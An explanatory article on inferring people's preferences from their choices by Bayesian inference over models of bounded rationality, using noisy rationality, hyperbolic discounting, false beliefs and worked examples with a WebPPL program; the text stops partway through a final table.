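# Inferring Preferences from Imperfect Choosers: Bayesian Inference over Models of Bounded Rationality

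## How are preferences inferred if people are assumed to be rational?

Preference inference means working out what a person values from what they do. Economists use it to estimate what commuters would pay for a shorter journey, psychologists study how people use it to guess one another's goals, and computer scientists want machines to use it to act for their users without a written list of everything those users want. A choice alone is never enough to identify a preference. Someone who orders the fish may love fish, may have misread the menu or may have pointed at random, so the observer has to assume something about how preferences lead to actions. The usual assumption is that people are rational, meaning that they choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, perhaps with occasional mistakes. A more recent approach considers several models of how the person makes decisions, such as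 biased, misinformed or short-sighted ones, and infers the preferences and the decision-making together, using nearly all the same methods as the rational approach.

### Decision problems and inverse planning

Most of this work describes a person's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical way to represent decisions made over time. It consists of states (how things stand now), the actions available in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) illustrate this with golf in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. The state is the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, and the transitions are uncertain because nobody can predict exactly where a shot, especially a difficult one, will land.

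A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much the person values it. Machine-learning papers often call it a reward function. In golf, for example, each stroke has a utility of −1. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

An action now changes which choices come later, so its immediate payoff is a poor guide to its worth. A cautious shot short of the lake and a heroic drive across it both cost one stroke. The quantity that separates them is Q(s, a), the total utility a person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on:

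Q(s, a) = U(s) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here U(s) is the utility of the current state, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The sum is over possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions available in each next state. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that reduces utility for each step of delay.

Planning goes from a utility function to a policy. Inverse planning, which computer scientists usually call inverse reinforcement learning, goes the other way, by Bayes' rule:

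P(U | actions) ∝ P(actions | U) × P(U)

P(U) is the prior, the observer's belief in a candidate utility function U before seeing any actions. P(actions | U) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with those preferences would have taken the observed actions. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior, the observer's belief after seeing the actions.

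The assumption of rationality enters through the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed choice given each possible preference. Baker and colleagues showed volunteers animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals and asked which goal it was heading for. When the dot went round a solid wall, it could have been heading for goal A or goal B. When the wall had a gap in it, volunteers watching the same detour thought B much less likely, since a dot heading for B would have gone straight through the gap. Their judgments changed because the dot had a different set of alternatives, even though its movement was identical. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) builds a general account of preference learning on this role of alternatives. A person who switches a robot off, for example, has passed over the option of letting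 it carry on. The observer often has to guess the set of options, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference.

### Why strict maximisation breaks

A strictly rational person always takes an action with the highest Q, so any other action has likelihood zero. Because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, a single action that is suboptimal under a hypothesis about the person's preferences permanently rules out that hypothesis.

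Suppose Ruth eats at the same canteen on ten working days and orders soup nine times and noodles once. The observer considers two utility functions: soup is worth 1 more to her than noodles, or noodles are worth 1 more than soup. If Ruth always chooses the meal she values more, each function makes at least one of the ten lunches impossible. Both get zero probability, including the true one, and Bayes' rule gives no answer. If the observer adds a third candidate, that Ruth doesn't care and tosses a coin, her ten lunches have probability 1/1024 under it. That is small, but the other two candidates give zero, so the observer becomes certain that Ruth has no preference, even though she ordered soup nine times out of ten.

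The problem in the toy canteen example is general. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that a utility function equal to zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so no data can rule it out. Economists face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, calls it statistical degeneracy. A model with one best action per state cannot explain why people in the same observed state make different choices.

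### Noisy rationality

The standard repair is to assume that people choose better actions more often, instead of always:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

This is called noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution of the same form in physics. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the choice is random, and as β grows, the person approaches a perfect maximiser. Jeon and colleagues show that in this limit, which is strict rationality, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option must be at least as good as every alternative.

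If two options differ in value by 1 and β = 2, the ratio of their exponentials is e², or about 7.39, so the person chooses the better option with probability 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and the worse one with probability 0.12. Ruth's ten lunches therefore have probability 0.038 if she prefers soup, 0.001 if she is indifferent, and about four in a billion if she prefers noodles. An observer who starts with equal priors ends up about 97.5 per cent confident that she prefers soup. The one bowl of noodles cuts the odds of soup against noodles by a factor of 7.4, but each of the other nine lunches raises them by the same factor.

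Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for full sequential problems. They assume that the person tries to maximise total utility and follows a policy that stays the same over time, which lets them multiply the probabilities of the separate actions into one likelihood. Testing a candidate utility function takes a lot of computation because each has its own Q, which has to be found by solving a planning problem. Their algorithm takes a random walk through the space of utility functions, visiting each in proportion to its posterior probability, and adjusts the previous plan at each step where it can.

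Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential formula by assuming that a person, on average, settles for an option within some margin of the best. The formula follows if the observer assumes nothing further, which technically means picking the distribution with maximum entropy. A wider margin means a lower β.

Economists derive the same formula from nearly the opposite assumption. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person makes no errors. Each option has a momentary extra appeal that the person feels but the observer cannot see. If these extras are independent and follow the type 1 extreme value distribution, a particular lopsided bell curve, the choice frequencies are exactly those given above. So Ruth may have chosen noodles by mistake, or she may really have wanted them that day. The difference doesn't affect the prediction of a single choice, but it matters for an assistant ordering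 her lunch, because a good assistant corrects mistakes and indulges cravings. The two interpretations also differ slightly in sequential problems. Ramachandran and Amir compute Q as if all later choices will be perfect, while the economists' version of Q takes into account the momentary extra appeal of later options.

### Where the method came from

Economists worked on this problem first. According to Rawat and Rust, Daniel McFadden's work of 1973 covered one-off choices, Rust extended it in 1987 to choices over time, under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Hotz and Miller found in 1993 how to estimate such models without solving the planning problem again for every candidate set of preferences. In machine learning, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumed optimal behaviour, found that a large set of utility functions fits any given policy, and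 proposed choosing the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir instead inferred a posterior distribution over utility functions. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and deliberately imperfect simulated agents, their estimates were substantially closer to the true utilities than those of the 2000 algorithm. A year after Ramachandran and Amir's work, Ziebart and colleagues modelled noise in the choice of whole routes rather than single actions. In 2009, Baker and colleagues brought inverse planning into psychology as a theory of how people read each other. Unlike the other work, this theory concerns what observers assume about other people, and observers could assume that people are rational when they are not.

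Applying noise to whole routes instead of single actions changes the predictions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from home to work, and two of them share their first road. If noise is applied at each junction, each first road gets half the probability, so the two routes that share a road get 25 per cent each and the third gets 50. Noise applied to whole routes gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues compared the two methods on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips kept back for testing, the whole-route model's predicted route matched 78.8 per cent of the distance driven, on average, against 77.3 per cent for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4 per cent for the assumption that drivers take the fastest road. Most of the gain came from learning preferences, and little came from the choice between the two kinds of noise. Rawat and Rust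 cite a 2024 study of Google Maps that used the approach on a much larger scale, fitting 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

### Strength of preference and the scale problem

A strict maximiser who prefers soup orders it every day, whether soup is worth 0.1 more than noodles or 3 more. A noisily rational person with β = 2 orders it 55 per cent of the time in the first case and 99.8 per cent in the second, so how often they make mistakes indicates how much they care. *Human irrationality* (2021) constructs an extreme case, a decision problem in which a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about the utility function and a noisily rational person's behaviour reveals it completely.

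However, β and the size of the utilities enter the formula only as a product. Ruth's 0.88 could come from β = 2 and a difference of 1, from β = 1 and a difference of 2, or from β = 0.1 and a difference of 20. Observing more of her lunch choices makes the estimate of the product more precise but can't separate the two factors. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) describe the same problem for two-player games in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves just like an erratic player with a lot at stake.

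One solution is to assume a value for either β or the scale of the utility function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, with β fixed, a noisily rational policy determines the utility function up to certain changes that shift utility between states or between possible next states. These changes do not include free rescaling. Virk and colleagues instead fix the overall size of the utility weights and estimate the noise. If the assumed size is wrong by some factor, their noise estimate is wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights are unaffected. Ziebart and colleagues leave β out of their formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, and then convert the taxi drivers' costs to seconds by assuming a motorway speed of 65 miles per hour.

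The convention is harmless for one person in one kind of situation, because rankings and trade-offs do not depend on it. It can mislead when we compare people. If Ruth's colleague orders soup only 60 per cent of the time, the colleague may like soup less than Ruth does or may pay less attention to lunch. Concluding that the colleague likes soup less assumes that the two have the same β.

### What noise leaves out

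Noisy rationality treats mistakes as independent of one another and less likely when the difference in utility between the options is larger, which describes inattentive clicking or a shaky hand fairly well. At β = 2, a person choosing between two options takes the worse one 45 per cent of the time when the difference is 0.1, 12 per cent when it is 1, and about one time in 400 when it is 3.

Random noise is a poor description of a mistake that has a cause. Suppose Ruth would enjoy soup more than noodles, by 1 unit of utility, but wrongly believes the soup contains peanuts, to which she is allergic. She orders noodles ten days running. Each order multiplies the odds that she prefers noodles by 7.4, so after ten orders an observer who started at even odds puts the odds of this false conclusion at about 485 million to one. Further orders would make the observer still more confident. Lowering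 β, which makes choices more random, does not help much, since a random chooser would have ordered soup now and then.

Simulations support this to varying degrees. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fits a noisy-rationality model to the behaviour of simulated people with known biases. The model fits some short-sighted behaviour well, but it fits strong optimism bias badly under any utility function. Even a good fit may not identify the true utility function. In one severely short-sighted case, all the candidate utility functions fitted about equally well.

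The maze experiments also suggest that behavior may look like noise only because the observer has considered too few hypotheses. In the simplest model that Baker and colleagues tried, with one fixed goal, a low β was the only possible explanation for a detour. A model in which the goal could change partway fit the animations of the first experiment far better (a log-likelihood of −642 against −774) and also came closer to the volunteers' judgments.

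People's mistakes often follow patterns. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list sensitivity to how a question is framed, excessive weight on losses and misjudged probabilities, among others, and note that many everyday problems are too hard for anyone to solve optimally. Decision-making limited by information, time, attention or computing power is called bounded rationality. The term goes back to Herbert Simon, who held that people satisfice, meaning they accept an option that is good enough. Noisy rationality is a crude model of bounded rationality because it treats the effects of every limit as random error. A better model has to specify the limit so that it predicts which mistakes will recur and when. The observer must then infer how Ruth decides as well as what she wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient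 to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observing her behaviour is not enough to tell the two apart.

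## How does inference over several decision models work?

An observer who doesn't know how Ruth decides can use Bayes' rule to infer both what she wants and how she decides. Each hypothesis pairs a utility function U with a decision model m, a procedure that turns the utility function into choices.

P(U, m | actions) ∝ P(actions | U, m) × P(U, m)

The model family is the set of decision models that the observer treats as possible. If noisy rationality is its only member, the formula is ordinary inverse planning. If it has more members, the observer calculates a likelihood for each utility function under each decision model, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

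### The components of an agent

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, worked this out for people who may be misinformed, may give in to temptation, or both. Their approach has its roots in Evans's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*. They describe an agent, the field's word for any decision-maker, by five components:

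θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, β)

The distribution p(s) gives the probability the agent assigns to each possible state of the world. U is the utility function. Y is the agent's type, which determines whether the agent gives less weight to later outcomes and, if so, whether it foresees how this will affect its later choices. The parameter k sets how steeply the weight falls with delay, and β is the reliability parameter of noisy rationality, written as α in the paper. The posterior over θ is again proportional to the likelihood times the prior.

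Evans and colleagues give each component an independent uniform prior over a bounded range. Before seeing any choices, the observer therefore assumes that a person's taste for doughnuts is unrelated to their weakness for temptation. The family of models also includes an agent with accurate beliefs and no discounting, so the observer can conclude that someone has no bias.

An observer who only wants to know the preferences marginalises over the agents' other components, adding up the posterior probabilities of all the agents that share each utility function.

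P(U | actions) = Σ P(θ | actions), summed over every θ that contains U

### The café and the doughnut shop

The calculation is short if there are only two possible preferences and two decision models. Omar eats either at a vegetarian café or at a doughnut shop. The observer starts with even odds on which he prefers, and even odds on whether he is a noisy chooser or a tempted one. A noisy chooser takes the option he prefers with probability 0.9, wherever he is. A tempted chooser does the same when he chooses in advance, but when he is standing beside the doughnut shop, he takes doughnuts with probability 0.8 if he prefers the café and 0.9 if he prefers doughnuts.

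The observer sees Omar buy doughnuts twice while beside the shop, and choose the café once in advance.

| Hypothesis | Doughnuts beside the shop | Doughnuts beside the shop | Café in advance | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, prefers café | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| Noisy, prefers doughnuts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| Tempted, prefers café | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.576 | 0.77 |
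| Tempted, prefers doughnuts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.11 |

All four hypotheses have a prior of one quarter, so each posterior is its likelihood divided by the sum of all four, 0.747. An observer who considers only the noisy model uses the first two rows and puts the probability that Omar prefers the café at 0.009/0.090 = 0.10. An observer who considers both models adds the two café rows and gets 0.585/0.747 = 0.78.

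The two observers have seen the same three meals but give the doughnut purchases different weight as evidence. If he is a noisy chooser, each purchase divides the odds that he prefers the café by 9. If he is a tempted chooser, it divides them by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, because he would probably have bought doughnuts whichever he preferred. The choice he made in advance multiplies the odds by 9 under both models. For an observer who considers both models, the two purchases lower the probability that he prefers the café from 0.50 to 0.29, and the choice in advance then raises it to 0.78.

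Their predictions also differ, but only in some situations. If Omar chooses in advance again, the observer with one model expects him to pick the café with probability 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.18, while the observer with two models expects this with probability 0.73. If he is beside the shop again, the first observer expects him to buy doughnuts with probability 0.82 and the second with probability 0.81. Someone who tested the two methods only on purchases beside the shop would find them about equally accurate and could easily miss that they reach opposite conclusions about what Omar wants.

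### Why not just pick the best model?

The tempted model fits Omar's meals much better than the noisy one, and after three meals its probability is 0.88. Using only the tempted model would be simpler, but the probability that Omar prefers the café would then also be 0.88, compared with 0.78 after marginalising over both models. A still cruder method keeps only the most probable row of the table and treats his preference for the café as certain.

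The simpler methods are overconfident because they ignore the 12 per cent chance that Omar is a noisy chooser, in which case he very probably prefers doughnuts. Suppose an assistant could buy him a non-refundable café subscription that gains him 1 unit of utility if he prefers the café and loses him 5 if he doesn't. The purchase is worthwhile only if the probability that he prefers the café is above 5/6, or about 0.83. An assistant that has settled on the tempted model buys the subscription, but one that marginalises over the models does not.

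Choosing by best fit also favours models that can explain the data only under a few parameter settings. Suppose there are ten equally likely utility functions. Model A gives the observed behaviour probability 0.9 under one of them and zero under the other nine, while model B gives it 0.3 under all ten. Best fit selects A, because its highest probability is three times B's. Averaged over the ten, A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.3, so an observer who began with even odds ends up 77 per cent confident in B. Averaging counted against temptation in one example that Evans and colleagues studied, because temptation could account for a walker's route only within a narrow range of utilities.

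### Preferences and biases become linked

Before the first meal, learning that Omar is prone to temptation would not have changed the observer's beliefs about which food he prefers. After the third, those beliefs depend heavily on which kind of chooser he is. The probability that he prefers the café is 0.88 if he is a tempted chooser and 0.10 if he is a noisy one. If a close friend convinced the observer that Omar never gives in to temptation, the observer's confidence that he prefers the café would drop from 0.78 to 0.10, even though the observer had seen no new meals. Likewise, if the observer learned for certain that Omar prefers the café, the probability that he is a tempted chooser would rise from 0.88 to 0.98.

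The link arises because only particular combinations of preference and decision model explain the meals. A noisy chooser who prefers the café would rarely have bought doughnuts twice, so that combination is now very unlikely, although its preference and its decision model both remain possible in other combinations. An observer who stored only the two summaries, 0.78 for the café and 0.12 for the noisy model, and multiplied them as if they were independent would give the combination a probability of 0.09 instead of its actual posterior of 0.01. The observer therefore has to keep the whole table and marginalise only for questions about preferences alone.

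### Temptation as discounting

The tempted chooser's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 are assumptions of the example. Evans and colleagues derive such behaviour from hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the utility of an outcome d steps away by

1/(1 + kd)

With k = 1, an outcome counts for half its utility when it is one step away, a third at two steps, and a tenth at nine. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so preferences can reverse as time passes. Slides by Evans and colleagues give the example of a choice between $70 in seven days and $80 in eight. Today these are worth 70/8 = 8.75 and 80/9 = 8.89, so the person prefers to wait for the $80. A week later the $70 is immediate and counts in full, while the $80 is still a day away and counts for 40, so the person takes the $70.

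Exponential discounting, which the factor γ produces in the formula for Q, never causes such a reversal. At 0.95 per day, the $80 is worth 1.09 times as much as the $70 from any distance, because both lose value at the same rate. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2016), cites a 1955 result by the economist Robert Strotz that any other smooth discount curve produces reversals, so the hyperbola is one choice among many. Economists often use a simpler curve, described by Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in which the present counts in full and the following periods have weights bδ, bδ² and so on. (Economists usually write β for b, which is unrelated to the β of noisy rationality.) When b is below 1, it further reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate.

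The 2016 model treats k as part of how the agent decides, which builds in a judgement about what counts as a mistake. In this model, "Omar prefers the café" means that the café has the higher utility when delays are ignored. One could object that Omar really does want doughnuts more when he is standing at the shop door, and that the model just gives priority to his earlier preference. Bayes' rule does not answer this objection. The online book does accept that rational people may genuinely have a steady preference for getting good things sooner, and argues that models of human preferences should be able to represent it.

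Restaurants in the 2016 model also have two utilities, one on arrival and one a step later. Doughnuts might give a utility of 6 when eaten and −2 afterwards, for a total of 4. At the shop door, with k = 1, the later discomfort counts half as much, so the doughnuts are worth 5. This lets the model represent food that is especially tempting at close range.

### Naive and Sophisticated agents

A discount curve alone doesn't determine what someone will do, because their choice also depends on what they expect to do later. *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), a set of lecture slides, describes three types of people that the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin distinguished in 1999. A time-consistent person has no bias toward the present. A naive person has this bias but wrongly expects to stick to today's plans, and a sophisticated person has it and knows it. Collins, in *Sophisticated present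 bias*, gives the example of people who know they will eat the cookies if there is a jar of them in the house.

Evans and colleagues build both kinds of discounter from one pair of equations:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(β × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

C(a; s, d) is the probability of choosing action a in state s when the agent thinks about that choice from d steps away. EU is the discounted utility the agent expects from the action, and E is an average over the next state s′ and the next action a′. Q was defined using the best next action, whereas EU averages over the actions the agent expects to take, including its slips.

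The types differ only in the distribution they draw a′ from. The Naive agent uses C(a′; s′, d + 1), as though its future self will still measure delays from today. The Sophisticated agent uses C(a′; s′, 0), as though its future self will measure delays from the moment it acts. Every agent acts with d = 0, so only the Sophisticated agent predicts its own behaviour correctly.

Suppose the café is worth 14 to Omar and doughnuts are worth 4, with k = 1 and almost no noise. The main road to the café passes a doughnut shop. A back road avoids the shop but takes longer. Another branch of the shop is close to where he starts, in a different direction.

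| Outcome | Steps until he eats | Value at the start | Value at the door of the shop on the main road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnuts at the nearby branch | 2 | 4/3 = 1.33 | |
| Doughnuts on the main road | 3 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/1 = 4.00 |
| Café by the main road | 6 | 14/7 = 2.00 | 14/4 = 3.50 |
| Café by the back road | 8 | 14/9 = 1.56 | |

If Omar is Naive, he sets off for the café by the main road because it has the highest value from the start, 2.00. He expects to still prefer the café when he reaches the door of the doughnut shop, because the doughnuts there are worth only 1.00 from the start. At the door, however, the doughnuts are worth 4.00 and the café 3.50, so he goes in, even though he passed up a chance to get the same doughnuts sooner.

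The same utility function produces a different route if he is Sophisticated. He works out in advance that at the shop door the doughnuts will be worth 4.00 to him and walking on 3.50, so he will give in. From where he stands now, the main road and its doughnuts are worth 1.00 and the back road is worth 1.56, so he takes the longer back road and eats at the café. If he doesn't discount at all and finds walking even slightly tiresome, he takes a third route, following the main road past the shop without stopping.

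A Sophisticated Omar doesn't always reach the café. If the back road were closed, he would go to the nearby branch, since he expects 1.33 from it and only 1.00 from the main road. If the café were worth more than 16, he would prefer it to the doughnuts even at the shop door, and he would correctly predict that he can resist them.

Many people probably fall somewhere between naive and sophisticated. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes a spectrum of agents from one to the other, but the 2016 model includes only the two ends, so it cannot exactly represent someone who half expects to give in.

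Discounting also changes how much noise the observer should expect. Two meals worth 14 and 4 that are both nine steps away have discounted values of 1.4 and 0.4. With β = 2, Omar chooses the better one 88 per cent of the time. If both are available immediately, the difference is 10 and he almost always chooses the better one. Under this formula, choices about the distant future therefore look erratic even when the person cares a lot about the outcome, and an observer who ignored the delay would underestimate how much they care.

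### The discount rate and the utilities

Omar's walk also shows how a link between preference and bias works when both are continuous quantities. Suppose the observer sees him pass up the nearby branch, take the main road and stop for doughnuts, and knows that he is Naive, that his choices contain no noise and that doughnuts are worth 4 to him. The café must have looked better than the nearby doughnuts at the start, and worse than the doughnuts at the shop door:

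4(1 + 6k)/(1 + 2k) < value of the café < 4(1 + 3k)

If k is 0.5, the café must be worth between 8 and 10. If k is 1, the range is 9.3 to 16, and if k is 2, it is 10.4 to 28. If k is below 1/6, no value explains Omar's choice, because temptation is too weak to turn him away from a café he wanted enough to set out for. The range of possible values depends on how steeply Omar discounts, so the observer needs a joint posterior over both. Evans and colleagues found a similar dependence in their posterior for a walker who avoided temptation.

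### False beliefs

The remaining component, p(s), represents the agent's beliefs about the world, which can be mistaken. The agent acts on these beliefs and revises them by Bayes' rule when it observes something new. Its expected utility becomes an average over the states it believes possible, which may not include the real one. If someone is 90 per cent sure that a noodle shop is open, and expects a utility of 10 if it is open and nothing if it is closed, the shop has an expected utility of 9 before discounting, even if it closed last month.

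If the observer at Ruth's canteen also has to infer her beliefs, one hypothesis is that she prefers soup but wrongly thinks it contains peanuts. This hypothesis makes each order of noodles at least as probable as a plain preference for noodles does, so ten orders no longer produce odds of 485 million to one that she likes noodles better. The observer stays unsure which explanation is right, and the answer depends heavily on how likely the mistaken belief was to begin with.

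### An agent as a program, and how to invert it

Evans and colleagues wrote their agents in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language. A program in such a language makes random choices as it runs, and the language can calculate the probability of each result given the observations. The agent is a function that draws an action at random, calculates the action's expected utility and adds β times that number to the logarithm of the run's weight. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the exponential formula of noisy rationality. The expected-utility function calls the agent function to determine what the agent will do next, and the two keep calling each other until the walk ends. A programmer can turn the Naive agent into the Sophisticated one by changing the delay passed to the agent function from d + 1 to 0.

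The observer is a program that contains another program, which models the chooser. In *social cognition*, a chapter of an online textbook, the inner program computes which button Sally will press on a vending machine if she wants a cookie, and the outer program infers what she wanted from the button she pressed. To give Sally a false belief, the programmer gives the inner program a model of the vending machine that differs from the real one.

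Omar's three meals need only a few lines. The first function gives the probability that he takes doughnuts, and the rest is the observer.

```
var pDoughnuts = function(likes, type, place) {
  return likes === 'doughnuts' ? 0.9 :
         (type === 'tempted' && place === 'beside') ? 0.8 : 0.1
}

Infer({method: 'enumerate'}, function() {
  var likes = uniformDraw(['cafe', 'doughnuts'])
  var type  = uniformDraw(['noisy', 'tempted'])
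  observe(Bernoulli({p: pDoughnuts(likes, type, 'beside')}), true)
  observe(Bernoulli({p: pDoughnuts(likes, type, 'beside')}), true)
  observe(Bernoulli({p: pDoughnuts(likes, type, 'advance')}), false)
  return likes
})
```

Enumeration runs the program once for every combination of its random draws. Here there are two preferences and two types, so there are four runs, each with a starting weight of one quarter. Each "observe" line multiplies the weight by the probability of what Omar did, with "true" standing for doughnuts and "false" for the café. The language then adds up the weights of the runs that return the same answer and divides by the total weight, which gives 0.78 for the café. Marginalising takes no separate step because the program returns only the preference. If the last line returned both the preference and the type, the result would be the four posteriors in the table.

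To model a realistic agent, the observer's program replaces the first function with the pair of functions that plan ahead and keeps the same structure. Quantities such as k and β can take any value in a range, so Evans and colleagues restrict each to a grid of points and enumerate those. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* does this for a person with a deadline who keeps putting off a task. The grid has eight values for the reward of finishing, five for the noise and five for the discount rate, including zero, which makes 200 possible agents. The program calculates how each agent would behave and weights the agent by how well that behavior matches what the person did on the observed days. The program for an observer who assumes that the person doesn't discount differs in one line, which fixes the discount rate at zero and so leaves 40 agents.

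Planning takes most of the computation. With three possible actions at each step, a direct calculation that looks ten steps ahead follows 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, sequences of actions, many of which pass through the same states. Dynamic programming stores each result the first time and reuses it, so the computation grows only polynomially with the number of states and steps. It doesn't reduce the number of agents on the grid, and ten values for each of six unknown quantities would make a million agents. Larger problems therefore need approximate methods, such as the random walk of Ramachandran and Amir.

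## When do the two methods draw different conclusions?

Omar's trips to the café are a simplified version of a problem that Evans and colleagues set in 2016. A walker moves square by square across a small map, called a grid world, and stops somewhere to eat. The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop, one slightly closer to the start. Two observers see the same walks, but one allows for only random mistakes, while the other also allows for temptation and false beliefs.

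### Three walks

On the first walk, the walker passes the nearer doughnut shop, takes the shortest road towards the café, and then turns off and eats at the farther doughnut shop. If the two branches are equally good and the walker knows the map, this route is a mistake under any preference. Someone who wanted doughnuts would have gone to the nearer branch, and someone who wanted the café would have kept walking. An observer who allows only random mistakes has to conclude that the walker is very erratic, which makes the route poor evidence of what the walker likes. An observer who also considers Naive agents can learn more about the walker's preferences because, as with Omar, only a limited range of values for the café would explain both setting out for it and giving in to the doughnuts on the way.

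On the second walk, the walker takes a long detour to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. The detour could be noise, or a Sophisticated agent's way of avoiding temptation. Evans and colleagues add that the noodle shop is closed and that the walker may not know this. The walker may have set out for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. In the posterior, the walker's taste for noodles is therefore linked to their beliefs about the shop. If they were nearly sure it was open, the route makes most sense if noodles have a high utility. If they thought it was closed, noodles could have any utility, because they would have ignored the shop regardless. An observer who assumes that the walker knows everything doesn't consider that the walker's favourite place might be one where they didn't eat.

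In the third case, the walker makes three trips. Two end at the doughnut shop, and one takes the long detour to the café. An observer whose models include time inconsistency assigns a posterior probability of 0.59 (±0.05) to the walker preferring the café. An observer whose models leave it out infers a preference for doughnuts and attributes the café trip to noise, which also makes its predictions about the next trip very uncertain. The first observer is only slightly confident in its conclusion, and its probability for the café would be higher if its prior made high noise less likely.

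### How people judged the same walks

Evans and colleagues argue that the richer model's conclusions are the sensible ones, and they tested this by asking people to judge the walks. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either the first walk or the second. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had watched two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. People rated giving in to temptation highest for the first walk and avoiding temptation highest for the second, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk. The experiment shows that people find temptation a good explanation for a strange route. It doesn't show whether they would use temptation to work out what someone likes, because the earlier trips had already revealed the walker's preference.

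The second experiment removed these hints. People saw no earlier trips and weren't told that the walker knew which places were open. Thirty-one people explained the first walk in their own words, and 40 explained the second. They favored temptation much less than people had in the first experiment. More often, they wrote that the walker hadn't known about the nearer doughnut shop, liked the farther one better, or had been heading for noodles. The model also ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. For both walks, its three most probable explanations, out of four, were the same as people's. That is a fairly easy test, since it only requires agreeing on which explanation comes last.

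In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips and were asked directly whether the walker preferred the café or the doughnut shop. Of these, 27 (54 per cent) chose the café. Evans and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 7 points, but that is about one standard error for a sample of 50. The 95 per cent interval is closer to plus or minus 14 points, which easily includes an even split. If all 50 people had chosen by tossing a coin, 27 or more would have picked the café about one time in three.

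The result counts against the idea that people simply add up the meals, because then nearly everyone would have said doughnuts. It is much weaker evidence that people reason as the model does. The similarity between 54 per cent and 0.59 is also less impressive than it looks, because the first is a share of people and the second is one observer's confidence. If fifty observers each thought the café 59 per cent likely and gave the likelier answer, all fifty would have said the café.

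Other experiments on how people interpret choices don't settle the matter either. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* reports one in which observers did not expect the people they watched to be perfect maximisers. Noisy rationality predicts this as well as a model with temptation does.

A larger sample would narrow the margins of error, but the model would still be compared only with human judgement. The walker was fictional, so there are no real preferences to check the model's inferences against. Agreement with human judges is evidence that the model captures how people ordinarily explain each other's choices, but people could be wrong in the same way as the model, for instance by seeing temptation where there is none. Evans and colleagues name more realistic problems and a standard other than human judgement as the priorities for further work.

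### Nine days to do a task

The two methods differ much more in a case that Steinhardt and Evans described in a 2017 essay. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She loses 1 unit of utility on the day she does it. Soon afterwards she receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day she has delayed. A perfectly rational Alice would do the task on the first day if R is large enough and otherwise never do it. Alice actually does it on the ninth day.

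Steinhardt and Evans compare an observer who assumes Alice is rational apart from an unknown amount of noise with one who also allows for hyperbolic discounting. After Alice has put off the task for six days, the first observer is very confident that she doesn't care about it, meaning R is less than the cost of the work. When she does the work on the ninth day, this observer's estimate of R jumps back to roughly where it started. The second observer never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care.

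A smaller version of the calculation shows where the jump comes from. Suppose the task is either not worth doing, with R = 0.5, or worth doing, with R = 4. The reward arrives the day after the work, and each day of delay reduces it by 0.1. Alice may be reliable (β = 10), erratic (β = 1) or a Naive discounter (β = 10 and k = 2).

| Hypothesis | Probability of waiting eight days | Probability of waiting eight days, then working |
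|---|---|---|
| Reliable, not worth doing | 0.99 | 0.000002 |
| Reliable, worth doing | 0.000006 | 0.000006 |
| Erratic, not worth doing | 0.006 | 0.0013 |
| Erratic, worth doing | 0.0016 | 0.0014 |
| Naive discounter, not worth doing | 1.00 | 0.00002 |
| Naive discounter, worth doing | 0.15 | 0.10 |

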